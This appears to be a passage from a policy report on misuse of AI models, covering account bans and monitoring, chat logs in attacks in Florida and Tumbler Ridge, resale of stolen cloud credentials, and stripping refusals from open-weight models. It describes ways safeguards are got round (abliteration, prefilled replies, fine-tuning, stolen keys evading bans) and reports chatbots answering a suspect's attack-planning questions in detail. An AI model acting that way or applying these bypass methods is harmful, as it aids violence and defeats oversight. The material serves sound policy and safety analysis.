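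These ratios vary greatly with the type of misuse. If 1 user in 1,000 were committing fraud, the same monitor would produce only about one false flag for each true one, and a provider might reasonably automate more of its decisions. For the rarest and most serious crimes, providers do better to treat a flag as a reason to look more closely or to make the model more cautious, because a delayed answer or a few extra refusals harm an innocent user much less than a ban.

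### What detection adds to the cost of a jailbreak

Each failed attempt may trigger a flag, and most of the prices and hours in the previous section don't include the accounts an attacker might lose as a result. An attacker using FAR.AI's method on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol should expect to need at least 500 candidates. If the attacker sent each candidate only once and the provider banned accounts after an average of 50 blocked attempts, the search would use up about ten accounts.

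The added cost depends on how hard the accounts are to replace. If a new account cost $5, which is another assumption, ten would add $50 to a search that FAR.AI put at $14,200 or more. If each account required a different person's government ID, the attacker would need ten identities, and many individual attackers would have to give up. A ban on its own therefore does little where anyone can open a new account in minutes. OpenAI says its approach to biology creates "meaningful friction" through refusals, blocks and bans, which is a realistic account of what bans can do.

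Each use of a jailbreak gives the provider another chance to notice it. Once it has been noticed, staff can search stored conversations for earlier uses, ban the accounts involved and train the model or its classifiers against the method. OpenAI tests Astra against jailbreaks from previous rounds of testing to make sure they no longer work. An attacker who needs the model for months may therefore have to find a new jailbreak several times, while someone who wants a single answer may get it before a reviewer opens the case.

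Attackers with enough money can open a very large number of accounts. *Anthropic Identifies Illicit Campaigns Targeting Its AI Models* (Miller, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The accounts had over 16 million exchanges with Claude, or nearly 700 each. Anthropic says it linked them through IP addresses, other technical data and shared infrastructure. The companies allegedly wanted training data, not help with weapons, and few attackers have their resources. Still, the case suggests that bans alone would not keep out a determined organisation, and that opening many accounts can create a pattern the provider can detect.

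### Published figures on bans

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans every six months.

| Source and period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | about 4% |
| Anthropic, January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | about 3% |
| Anthropic, July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | about 3% |
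| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | about 11% |

The number of accounts Anthropic banned rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026. Anthropic does not explain the rise or break the total down by type of violation. It also bans people for opening an account from a country it does not serve or for breaking its terms of service, so the total does not show how many banned users wanted help with serious harm. Because the total counts accounts, someone banned from ten accounts could be counted ten times.

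In the latest period, the number of bans Anthropic overturned was about 0.4% of the number it imposed. Most bans may well have been correct, but wrongly banned users may also find it easier to open another account than to appeal. Appeals succeeded more often than before, which could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more people, or that it became more willing to correct them.

Much less is known about how often AI companies warn each other about misusers. OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 malicious networks since February 2024 and that it shares what it learns with partners "where appropriate", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. Anthropic's figures do not include any warnings it gives to other AI companies. Without such warnings, a user banned by one provider can open an account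 with another that has no record of the earlier misuse.

US law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. In 12,614 of them, the file matched the digital fingerprint of known material. Jailbreaks are harder to share as fingerprints because an attacker can reword them, and a question about a virus may be innocent or not depending on who asks it.

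### Traces left by a model on private hardware

This monitoring doesn't happen when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer. An attacker can make hundreds of failed attempts without alerting anyone, so they need only computing power and time to keep trying. If the attacker rents a server instead, the rental company has billing and connection records, though it may never look at the conversations.

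The attacker still leaves some traces. A website may record who downloaded the model, and a shop may record who bought the hardware. But a popular open-weight model can have millions of downloads a month, presumably almost all of them for harmless reasons. The base-rate problem is much worse than on a hosted service, because investigators have no conversations to help them pick out a dangerous user. These records are more useful once there is a suspect. The police may then seize the suspect's computer and find the model, its output or saved conversations.

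The crime also leaves evidence, whichever kind of model the attacker used. Someone planning a biological attack has to obtain materials and equipment, and sellers may notice an unusual order. An intruder leaves records on the victim's network, and an extortionist has to collect the money.

An attacker who uses a hosted model leaves records with the provider in addition to all of this evidence. The provider may notice the attacker before any harm is done, when nobody else has reason to be suspicious. With a local model, investigators usually have to wait for an unusual purchase, a tip from someone who knows the attacker, or the attack itself.

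## Chat logs in police investigations of violent attacks

Four violent attacks between January 2025 and February 2026 show how provider records work in practice. Each attacker or accused attacker had talked to a chatbot beforehand. In one case, the provider had banned the attacker's account eight months before the attack without telling the police.

### How investigators get the conversations

The simplest way for police to get a suspect's chat logs is to seize their phone or computer. If the suspect is still logged in, police with the authority to search the device can read the chat history in the app without the provider's help. If the suspect has deleted the chats, the provider may still have a copy for a few weeks.

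Police can also ask the provider directly. In the United States, they can generally get account details, such as a name, with a subpoena (a formal demand for records). To get the conversations, they generally need a search warrant, which requires persuading a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime. In an emergency, a provider may hand over data without either if it believes that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

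The table combines figures from OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, which covers the second half of 2025, with the newer totals in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

| Type of request | Received, July to December 2025 | Led to disclosure | Accounts disclosed | Received, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account details only | 224 | 146 | 307 | 620 |
| Content of conversations | 75 | 62 | 84 | 146 |
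| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 | 28 |

Government requests to OpenAI for content nearly doubled from one half-year to the next, and the other two kinds of request nearly tripled. These figures cover all government requests, so violent attacks may account for a small part of them. In 2025, OpenAI disclosed data for most of the content requests but for only one of the ten emergency requests.

Finally, the company can report a user on its own initiative. OpenAI did this more than 200 times between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). It had received fewer content requests than that in the previous six months. The company's own reports may therefore have become the more common way for conversations to reach the police, although a report can also lead to a formal request for the rest of the account.

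### Las Vegas and Finland

The Las Vegas and Finnish cases are the least documented of the four. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that the person behind the Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas in January 2025 had used ChatGPT to seek guidance on explosives and evading the police. The magazine attributes this to investigation logs but doesn't specify whether the logs came from a device or from OpenAI.

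In May 2025 a 16-year-old in Finland stabbed three female classmates. The attacker had spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot, according to an analysis by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology that the magazine Security Management cites. The magazine does not name the chatbot or explain how the conversations came to light. Neither account establishes that the attacker needed the chatbot to carry out the attack.

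### Florida State University

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded several others. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student then aged 20, with two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted murder. He has pleaded not guilty, according to CBS News' *Florida opens criminal investigation into OpenAI*.

OpenAI says it learned of the FSU shooting in late April, identified an account it believed to be the suspect's, and shared this information with the police. About a year later, the State Attorney's Office released the conversations to reporters. WLRN's *Alleged FSU shooter consulted ChatGPT on when to attack* (2026) counts more than 13,000 messages, the earliest from March 2024. NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* reports that more than 200 AI messages are in evidence. If they all come from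 this account, they make up about 1.5% of its messages.

Much of the rest is ordinary conversation about history, Christianity, exercise and video games, according to WKMG's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026). But the user also wrote about suicide and returned several times to the Oklahoma City bomber. About two hours before the shooting, he asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university. In WKMG's account, he then asked how many victims it would take to get media coverage, and went on to ask about guns and the busiest time at the student union, where the shooting took place. ChatGPT answered these questions in detail.

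If WKMG has the order right, the clearest signs of a plan appeared in the last two hours. In that time OpenAI would have had to flag the conversation, review it and contact the police, and the police would have had to find him. OpenAI would have had more time to act on the earlier messages, but they gave much less reason for alarm, because most people who write about suicide or ask about terrorists never attack anyone.

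A jury was due to hear the case in October 2026, but the court has moved the trial to 8 June 2027. According to WTXL's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*, the defence still has many issues to work through, including Ikner's mental status. In May, his lawyer argued that the chat logs and the state's investigation of OpenAI made the case complicated, but the judge disagreed, according to WUWF's *The accused gunman in last year's FSU shooting* (2026). No court has yet decided whether Ikner was the gunman or whether ChatGPT contributed to the attack.

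Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened the criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. He said that if a person had given the same answers, his prosecutors would charge that person with murder, but he acknowledged that he wasn't certain the company could be criminally liable. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged any crime.

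No criminal charge against OpenAI is publicly known. Uthmeier instead sued the company on 1 June, and on 28 September he asked the court to stop it from developing new models without independent safeguards (WLRN, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026). He also called that month for criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in criminal activity (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026), perhaps because he doubts that existing law is enough.

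The family of Tiru Chabba, who died in the FSU shooting, is suing OpenAI in federal court. A survivor, Reese Gourley, sued in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the shooting. It argues that chatbots are not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT is not legally a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It also argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). This last defence seems stronger for the months before the attack than for the two hours before it.

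### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school and apparently shot herself.

OpenAI had known about her since the previous June. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected her ChatGPT account and human reviewers had examined it. OpenAI banned the account for breaking its usage policy but did not tell the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". After the attack, when her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for recognising returning banned users had missed. It shared that account with the police too.

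How OpenAI decided not to tell the police is disputed. Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school sued the company on 2 September. They allege that an internal safety team recommended telling the police and that OpenAI's leaders overruled it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). They also claim that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has publicly apologised for the failure to report the account.

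British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September, accusing OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting a mass shooting. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) counts 37 other lawsuits in the United States. No court has ruled on these claims, and outsiders can't check them against the conversations as they can in the Florida case. OpenAI gave the chat logs to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the shooting but refused to show them to the province, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*.

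### OpenAI's rule for reporting users to the police

According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's published rule in 2025 let human reviewers report a user to law enforcement if they judged the user to be an imminent threat to others. Even this rule angered many users, according to Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*.

O'Leary's letter, dated 26 February 2026, sets out more flexible criteria than the old test, which depended on whether reviewers could see a plan. Reviewers can now refer a user who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack if they still see a possible risk of imminent violence. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account today. OpenAI published much the same rule in April.

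NPR describes the changes as a response to the shooting, but O'Leary dates the new criteria to "several months" before her letter, which would put them before the attack. If she is right, OpenAI did not apply its loosened rule to Van Rootselaar's account, which it had already banned. Rechecking old bans for violence would have been a fairly small job compared with monitoring every new conversation. The promises that clearly came after the attack were a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in the automated system.

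Anthropic has also reported users but has not published a threshold for doing so, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). In August a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. He said he had been joking, and he had not been charged by early September. About six weeks after the man's message, a woman in Florida wrote that she would shoot up a sheriff's office. She said she used Claude as a diary, but she was arrested and now faces a felony charge.

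### Whether providers should report more people

British Columbia argues in its lawsuit that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge attack. That is possible, but the call would have come eight months before the attack, and nobody knows what the police would have found or been allowed to do. A stronger argument for reporting is that the police can combine a worrying conversation with information the company doesn't have, such as earlier complaints or the person's access to guns.

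There is little evidence that reports prevent attacks. OpenAI says its reports help disrupt violent plots, but Rijo notes that it has not published how many led to arrests or charges, and that it linked to only two news stories in support. One concerned a cyberstalking case in Florida. In the other, Brazilian police arrested a farmer they accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack officers. He was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, so he was arrested in June, before the quarter OpenAI was describing. He denies guilt, and his lawyer says OpenAI handed over only his questions, not ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 but has not committed to including referral counts by country.

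The main arguments against a lower threshold for reporting chats to the police concern privacy and false reports. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, the law professor Michael Geist compares chatbots to email, which few people would want Google to monitor and report to the police. He says OpenAI's high standard sounds reasonable, but he wants companies to be more open about it. The sociologist Mike Zajko adds that much of what people type, including messages from people with mental health problems, could suggest some kind of harm, and that the police often lack the expertise to assess it. OpenAI warned that too much enforcement can distress young people and their families.

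A simple model shows why reasonable people disagree. Reporting a user does more good than harm if:

p × e × H > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the chance that the user would attack if not reported, e is the chance that a report prevents the attack, H is the harm of the attack and C is the harm of reporting an innocent person. Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as harmful as a false report, and a report has a 10% chance of preventing the attack. The provider should then report anyone with more than about a 1% chance of attacking, even though nearly everyone near that threshold would be innocent. If a report has only a 1% chance of preventing the attack, the threshold rises to about 9%.

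The argument therefore depends heavily on what the police can do with a report. A lower threshold could make each report less effective, because officers would have more of them to read. The police also need to receive reports quickly. Anthropic took from a Friday afternoon to the following Tuesday morning to notify the San Francisco police about the man with the rifle, which would have been too slow for someone planning to act within hours.

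### What the cases suggest about the choice of route

None of the accounts of these four attacks describes a jailbreak. In the Florida case, the published conversations suggest that the user didn't need one, since ChatGPT answered ordinary questions about guns, news coverage and a busy building. Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN got similar results when they posed as people planning attacks. According to Security Management, eight of the ten chatbots they tried helped in more than half of their responses, even though the questions hinted at a violent motive. The hours and prices that testers report for universal jailbreaks probably mattered little to people asking questions like these.

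That may change as providers tighten their rules. OpenAI announced in October that ChatGPT would give all users less detail about past mass attacks and would be able to end conversations with users who keep fixating on hurting another person. Some users might then rephrase their questions, try another provider or look for a model they can run themselves.

There is also little sign that these users hid who they were. OpenAI found the account it linked to Ikner after the shooting, and found Van Rootselaar's second account once her name was public. British Columbia alleges that the company already held a name, an email address and IP addresses for both of her accounts. She got around a ban by opening another account, but that hides much less than using a stolen identity. The Las Vegas attacker asked about evading the police on a service that could keep a record of the question, so even a person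 who worries about being caught may not consider that the chat could become evidence.

The logs did not prevent the attack in any of the four cases. They helped to explain the Florida shooting afterwards, and in Tumbler Ridge they revealed a missed chance to warn the police. But a list of completed attacks leaves out any that logs helped to prevent. If a report leads the police to intervene early, it may never become clear whether there would have been an attack. The Brazilian and Florida arrests might have prevented attacks, or they might have been false alarms.

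The list is also biased towards hosted models, because a provider's log can survive even if the attacker's phone is destroyed. Someone who plans an attack with a model on their own computer leaves no such log, so the police may never find out that a model was involved, and the conversation may be lost if the computer is destroyed.

Even a moderate bias makes a few cases hard to interpret. Suppose that half of all attackers who consulted a model used a local one, and that investigators discovered 80% of the hosted cases but only 20% of the local ones. Hosted models would account for four in five known cases, and the chance that three known cases all involved hosted models would be 0.8³, or about 51%. The three known cases involving ChatGPT are therefore not enough to establish that attackers rarely use local models. Still, few people like these attackers probably run a model themselves, given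 how readily a free chatbot answers. Police could help settle the question by looking for local models on the computers they seize and reporting when they find none.

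## Stolen cloud credentials and resold model access

An attacker can also use a hosted model through somebody else's account. Thieves steal the keys or passwords that a company uses to reach a model through a cloud service, pool them with other stolen credentials and sell access to the pool. The cloud service then bills the company for the buyers' use. Security researchers call this LLMjacking.

### How it became a business

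Sysdig, a cloud security company, coined the word "LLMjacking" in May 2024. *LLMjacking*, by its researcher Brucato (2024), describes attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to try to reach Anthropic's Claude models. Their software could check credentials for ten AI services. Brucato also found signs of a relay program that lets many people share a pool of stolen accounts without seeing the keys. He concluded that the attackers probably meant to sell access, though he said they might have been after training data.

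Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reports that requests to models through stolen access rose tenfold in July 2024. According to CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate*, most of the prompts were for role-play, and many attacks came from countries such as Russia, where the big technology companies restrict access. Much of the early demand therefore seems to have come from people who wanted a chatbot for free, or in a place where they couldn't buy one. A large trade in stolen access does not by itself mean that many people use it to plan serious harm.

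*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a three-part supply chain for reselling model access that was operating by early 2026. Automated scanners look for AI systems that their owners have left open to the internet. A second operation checks which of them work and how good their answers are, usually within two to eight hours of a scan. A website then sells access to models from more than 30 providers. It advertises on Discord and Telegram and accepts PayPal and cryptocurrency.

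Cohen and Fogel work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. Their decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions over about 36 days, an average of 972 a day. The total is a poor guide to how many people bought access, because it counts attempts rather than sales, and by late January about 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for ways into companies' internal networks. Cohen and Fogel also present the operation as the first LLMjacking campaign traced to a commercial marketplace. That claim is narrower than it sounds, because a year earlier Microsoft had described a network selling stolen access with several tiers of service.

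In *LLMjacking*, another Sysdig report, Morin (2026) argues that the market lowers the barrier to entry because people without technical skill can now buy stolen access. This is right about access, but the buyer still has to get a harmful answer out of the model, and the seller may or may not help with that.

### Prices and losses

Most of the published figures come from security companies, which have a commercial interest in large numbers. The best known is that LLMjacking costs a victim $46,000 a day. Brucato calculated it in the May 2024 report:

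500,000 tokens per minute × $0.016 per 1,000 tokens × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

The price is the average of the input and output prices for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. The calculation assumes that the thieves use the victim's entire quota in four of the cloud company's regions every minute of the day, or nearly 2.9 billion tokens. The result is the most that one victim could have owed under the prices and limits of the time. Brucato presented it as a worst case, and *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026), a later Sysdig report, again called it a modelled worst case.

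Sysdig (2024) also reports that an attack left one victim owing $30,000 after three hours. In the same press release, Sysdig warns that an operation "can cost more than $100,000 per day" if nobody stops it, although it describes the money as already "lost" in the heading above that sentence.

| Figure | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| $46,080 a day | Brucato | Worst case, calculated from Claude 2's prices and usage limits |
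| More than $100,000 a day | Sysdig | Projection for an operation that nobody stops |
| $30,000 in three hours | Sysdig | One victim's bill |
| 40% to 60% below list price | Cohen and Fogel | Resale prices at one marketplace |

None of these is a typical loss. A security company is more likely to publicise a large bill than a small one, and owners who notice early may never report the theft.

Large token counts can also represent fairly small sums of money. Clark writes that by 2025 the black market was brokering "billions of stolen tokens". At Claude Fable 5.2's list prices, a billion tokens split evenly between input and output would cost $24,000, so selling a few billion would be a modest business.

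The discount matters little to someone who wants only a few answers. A long exchange with Fable 5.2 (100,000 tokens in each direction) costs $4.80 at list price, so paying half price would save $2.40. The discount matters more to someone searching for a jailbreak. FAR.AI's lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol was $14,200. If all of that went on API fees, the marketplace's discounts would cut it to between about $5,700 and $8,500, and thieves who used the stolen keys themselves would pay nothing.

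### What stolen access changes and what it leaves in place

When access is stolen, the company that owns the account pays for the buyer's usage. If the provider's monitoring flags a conversation, the provider's records first lead to that company. If the provider then suspends the account, the company loses access, but the buyer can move to another account in the reseller's pool, so bans are much less of an obstacle. People whom the provider has already banned, or who live in countries it doesn't serve, can also get access this way.

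A stolen key doesn't change the model's refusal training or the classifiers that screen its requests and answers. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from the lawsuit over stolen access to the Azure OpenAI Service, describes the safeguards on the OpenAI models Microsoft sells there. By default, classifiers check both the prompt and the output, a separate system looks for patterns of abuse, and Microsoft stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days. These safeguards apply no matter who holds the key, so a buyer who wants forbidden help still needs a jailbreak.

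The exceptions are customers with special permissions. Microsoft lets some approved customers loosen the filters and others turn off abuse monitoring, in which case Microsoft doesn't store their prompts. A thief with such a customer's key would presumably get the same settings. Accounts in verified access programmes are even more valuable to thieves because the model refuses their holders far less often. This helps explain why OpenAI requires individual members to use a physical security key.

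The account owner may never learn what the thieves asked the model. Brucato notes that the standard log on Amazon's model service records model calls but not the prompts or answers, unless the customer has turned on fuller logging. A victim could therefore discover the theft from the bill and still be unable to tell the police what the thieves used the model for.

### Why stolen access is unreliable

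The account's owner pays for the stolen use, so they have a strong reason to end it. Morin advises companies to treat an unexpected jump in AI spending as a possible break-in and to have their security staff look at it as well as their accountants. If the owner or the provider cancels the key, everyone using it loses access. teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform* reports that Microsoft discovered the misuse of its customers' keys in July 2024 and revoked the access.

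Spending alarms work best against heavy use. A few questions to Fable 5.2 cost less than a dollar, which few companies would notice. But a reseller's customers share stolen keys, and together they may spend thousands of dollars in an afternoon. A customer who asks only a few questions can therefore still lose access when the others' spending sets off an alarm.

A reseller with a large pool of keys can replace a cancelled one, so the interruption may be short. It can still disrupt a long project, especially if the replacement gives access to a different model. Buyers also have no easy way to check that they are getting the advertised model. A dishonest seller could substitute a cheaper one, and buyers who knew the access was stolen can hardly report the fraud to the police.

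Buying stolen access also creates legal risks that an ordinary customer doesn't have, because using an account without permission can be illegal even if every question is harmless. The seller could identify the buyer too, and may hold payment details, chat messages and a copy of everything the buyer typed.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft's lawsuit against ten unidentified people, filed in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, is the best public test of whether such people stay anonymous. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the network Storm-2139 and divides its members into creators who built the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users. According to the complaint, the defendants generated thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft alleges that the tools also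 helped users get around its content filters, which a stolen key does not switch off.

The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation and unsealed the case in January 2025. Members then speculated about one another's identities in online channels that Microsoft was watching. Some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and others wrote to the lawyers and blamed fellow members.

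By 27 February, about two months after filing the suit, Microsoft had named four people, whom it places in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations. In the complaint, Microsoft describes the people it names as providers of the network's infrastructure.

The users were harder to identify. The complaint lists seven, none by real name. Four are listed by an online alias and three only by the country where they appear to live (Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark). The sender of one email to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that a single relay had more than 3,500 users. Nobody has confirmed that number, and the sender may have wanted to get a rival into trouble. If the number is roughly right, the seven users Microsoft sued would equal at most about 0.2% of that relay's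 user count.

Their anonymity may not be very secure, however. The complaint alleges that the network's relay recorded users' prompts and saved copies of their images on a server in Virginia. Investigators who obtained that server, or persuaded a seller to cooperate, might be able to match prompts to people. This was also a private company's civil case about images, whereas police investigating a planned attack would have search warrants and probably more help from other countries.

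Microsoft sued the three users in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark over alleged unauthorised access, even though they did not appear to have made anything that broke its rules. A paying customer who asked the same harmless questions would have faced no penalty.

Microsoft said in February 2025 that it was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in the United States and abroad. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's list of its cases with entries up to June 2026, reports that the company seized domains from Storm-2139 but mentions no arrests or sentences in that case. It does report arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt for two groups that sold phishing tools. The accusations against the four named people remain allegations.

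Microsoft believes its lawsuit strongly deterred the network's members. The lawsuit does not seem to have deterred the trade as a whole, since Cohen and Fogel found a marketplace selling access openly less than a year after Microsoft named its defendants. They traced the marketplace to someone who uses several aliases, and it was still running when they published.

### An attack tool running on someone else's open model

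Open-weight models can also be misused at somebody else's expense. On 12 June 2026, Clark's team at Sysdig saw a person connect an automated hacking tool to a model server that its operator had left open to the internet without a password. The tool used the model to decide each step as it scanned a target, matched the target's software to known flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tried to break in. It ran for about eight and a half hours, then for about six and a half more two days later. The tool's developer kept adding and rewriting parts in the meantime.

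The tool attacked only private test systems, including practice applications the developer had set up. Clark says its purpose is unclear and could be legitimate, although using the server without permission is illegal. The case is evidence that someone used the server to build an attack tool, but not that the tool harmed anyone.

The arrangement lets an attacker use an open model without owning the hardware, while the server's owner pays for the electricity and computing time. The attacker has no per-token bill or quota, which suits a tool that makes hundreds of requests in a single attack. As with any downloaded model, no provider screens the requests, but any refusal training remains. The tool's instructions included wording meant to keep the model cooperative, and in its first attempts the tool also requested a version of Meta's Llama whose refusals somebody had already removed.

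Capability is a more serious limit. The tool requested at least seven models by name. Three were older hosted models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which a server of this kind cannot supply, so the developer probably designed the tool to work with paid services too. The other four were open-weight models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. Even the largest has only 2.5% as many parameters as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Researchers have counted about 175,000 exposed servers of this type in more than 130 countries, but the count doesn't show how many run a powerful model. A company that has paid for the hardware to run Kimi has more reason to secure its servers.

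Clark calls this kind of computing power "unattributed", meaning that nobody can tie its use to a particular person, but his own report gives some reason to doubt that. Because Sysdig could observe the server, it captured the tool's complete instructions and traced the connections to home internet addresses in India, mostly in Hyderabad. The person would have revealed none of this by running the model at home. Still, most owners of exposed servers are probably not watching them, and would notice little more than a heavier load on the machine.

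*Bring Your Own Agent*, from another security company, Zenity, describes similar attempts. On 19 March 2026, a user connected an exposed server to a collection of more than 150 hacking tools. In a separate case, the attacker had a real target, and Zenity says it blocked the attack before it could finish.

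## Removing the safeguards of an open-weight model

Undoing the refusal training of a smaller downloaded model now takes minutes and very little money. Most people who want a model without refusals don't need to do it themselves, because others have already published thousands of modified copies.

### Three ways the safeguards stop working

Developers train a model to refuse by giving it examples of refusing, and somebody else can undo this by training it further on examples of complying. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, point out that this often removes refusals without teaching the model anything new. Further training sometimes weakens safeguards by accident. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, found that even training on harmless material made models more willing to give harmful answers.

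A technique called abliteration suppresses a model's refusals without any training. A model turns each request into long lists of numbers as it works out an answer, and researchers found in 2024 that a single pattern in those numbers largely determines whether it refuses. Someone who has the weights can edit them to remove most of the pattern's effect. The model keeps most of its knowledge but loses most of its tendency to refuse.

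Someone who runs an open-weight model can sometimes bypass its safeguards without changing the weights. A hosted provider can restrict which parts of a conversation its customers write, but someone who runs the model controls all of it, including the opening words of the model's answer. If those words are cooperative, the model will sometimes continue that way. This is strictly a jailbreak, but there is no provider to block it.

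### Money, time and skill

Steering takes almost no computation beyond running the model, but in its simplest form it doesn't work very well. Kuo and colleagues tried it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta with no special defences. The model answered 5% to 13% of harmful requests before steering, depending on the test, and 10% to 20% after. Suppressing the refusal signal instead raised the share to between 85% and 97%.

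Before November 2025, that second method required a working knowledge of a model's internals, according to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). A free tool then automated it. Producers had been publishing about 89 original modified models a month, and over the next four and a half months they averaged about 338.

The Financial Times used the tool to remove the safeguards of Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) that the work once took a senior data scientist and that a laptop costing about $400 is now enough. Alice sells safety testing to model developers, and such a laptop could handle only a small model.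 But the Financial Times' test supports his main point that the work no longer takes a senior data scientist.

Further training costs slightly more. *Token Buncher* (2025) puts it at between 1 and 1.83 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is an hour's use of one of the chips that run AI models), or $3 to $5.50 assuming a price of $3 an hour. Training a model to follow instructions from scratch would take between 500 and 2,560 GPU-hours, so removing the refusals from the developer's finished model is far cheaper. Whoever does this also has to find suitable training examples and notice if the model is getting worse. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether finding the examples is a real obstacle.

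These tests used models far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tampering with a model of that size would cost more, if only because loading it takes powerful hardware. But only one person has to pay for this if they publish the modified model.

### Copies that other people have published

Counts of modified copies on Hugging Face depend on what the researchers include. For example, an original model with five compressed versions could count as one model or six.

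| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Models without refusals, data to March 2025 | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | Original modified models, January 2024 to early March 2026 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Compressed versions of modified models, same period | 8,164 |
| WXXI News | Models with the refusal signal suppressed, May 2026 | more than 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | Models labelled as having their safeguards removed, July 2026 | more than 6,500 |

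This practice has grown quickly. According to *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), people created 42 such models in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. WXXI News reports about 600 abliterated models for 2024, a tenth of the number in May 2026.

The modified models that 10a Labs counted, including compressed versions, make up about 0.4% of the public model repositories on Hugging Face. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found 2,669,509 public model repositories there in total on 28 February 2026. The 10a Labs counts are approximate because the company used an AI model to sort its search results and did not check the sorting by hand.

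The compressed versions matter most to people without much skill or equipment. Compression shrinks a model so that it runs on an ordinary computer, and other people make an average of 2.4 compressed versions of each original. About 41% of all the entries have between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits consumer hardware. To use a small model, most users need only a download and some disk space. There are fewer modified copies of the largest models, and they require much better equipment.

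Download counts are harder to interpret than the number of copies. The models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. But the tenth most popular model had 2.6 million, so the top ten accounted for at least 14% of the total, and a typical model probably had far fewer than the average. The maker of the automated tool claimed to the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times.

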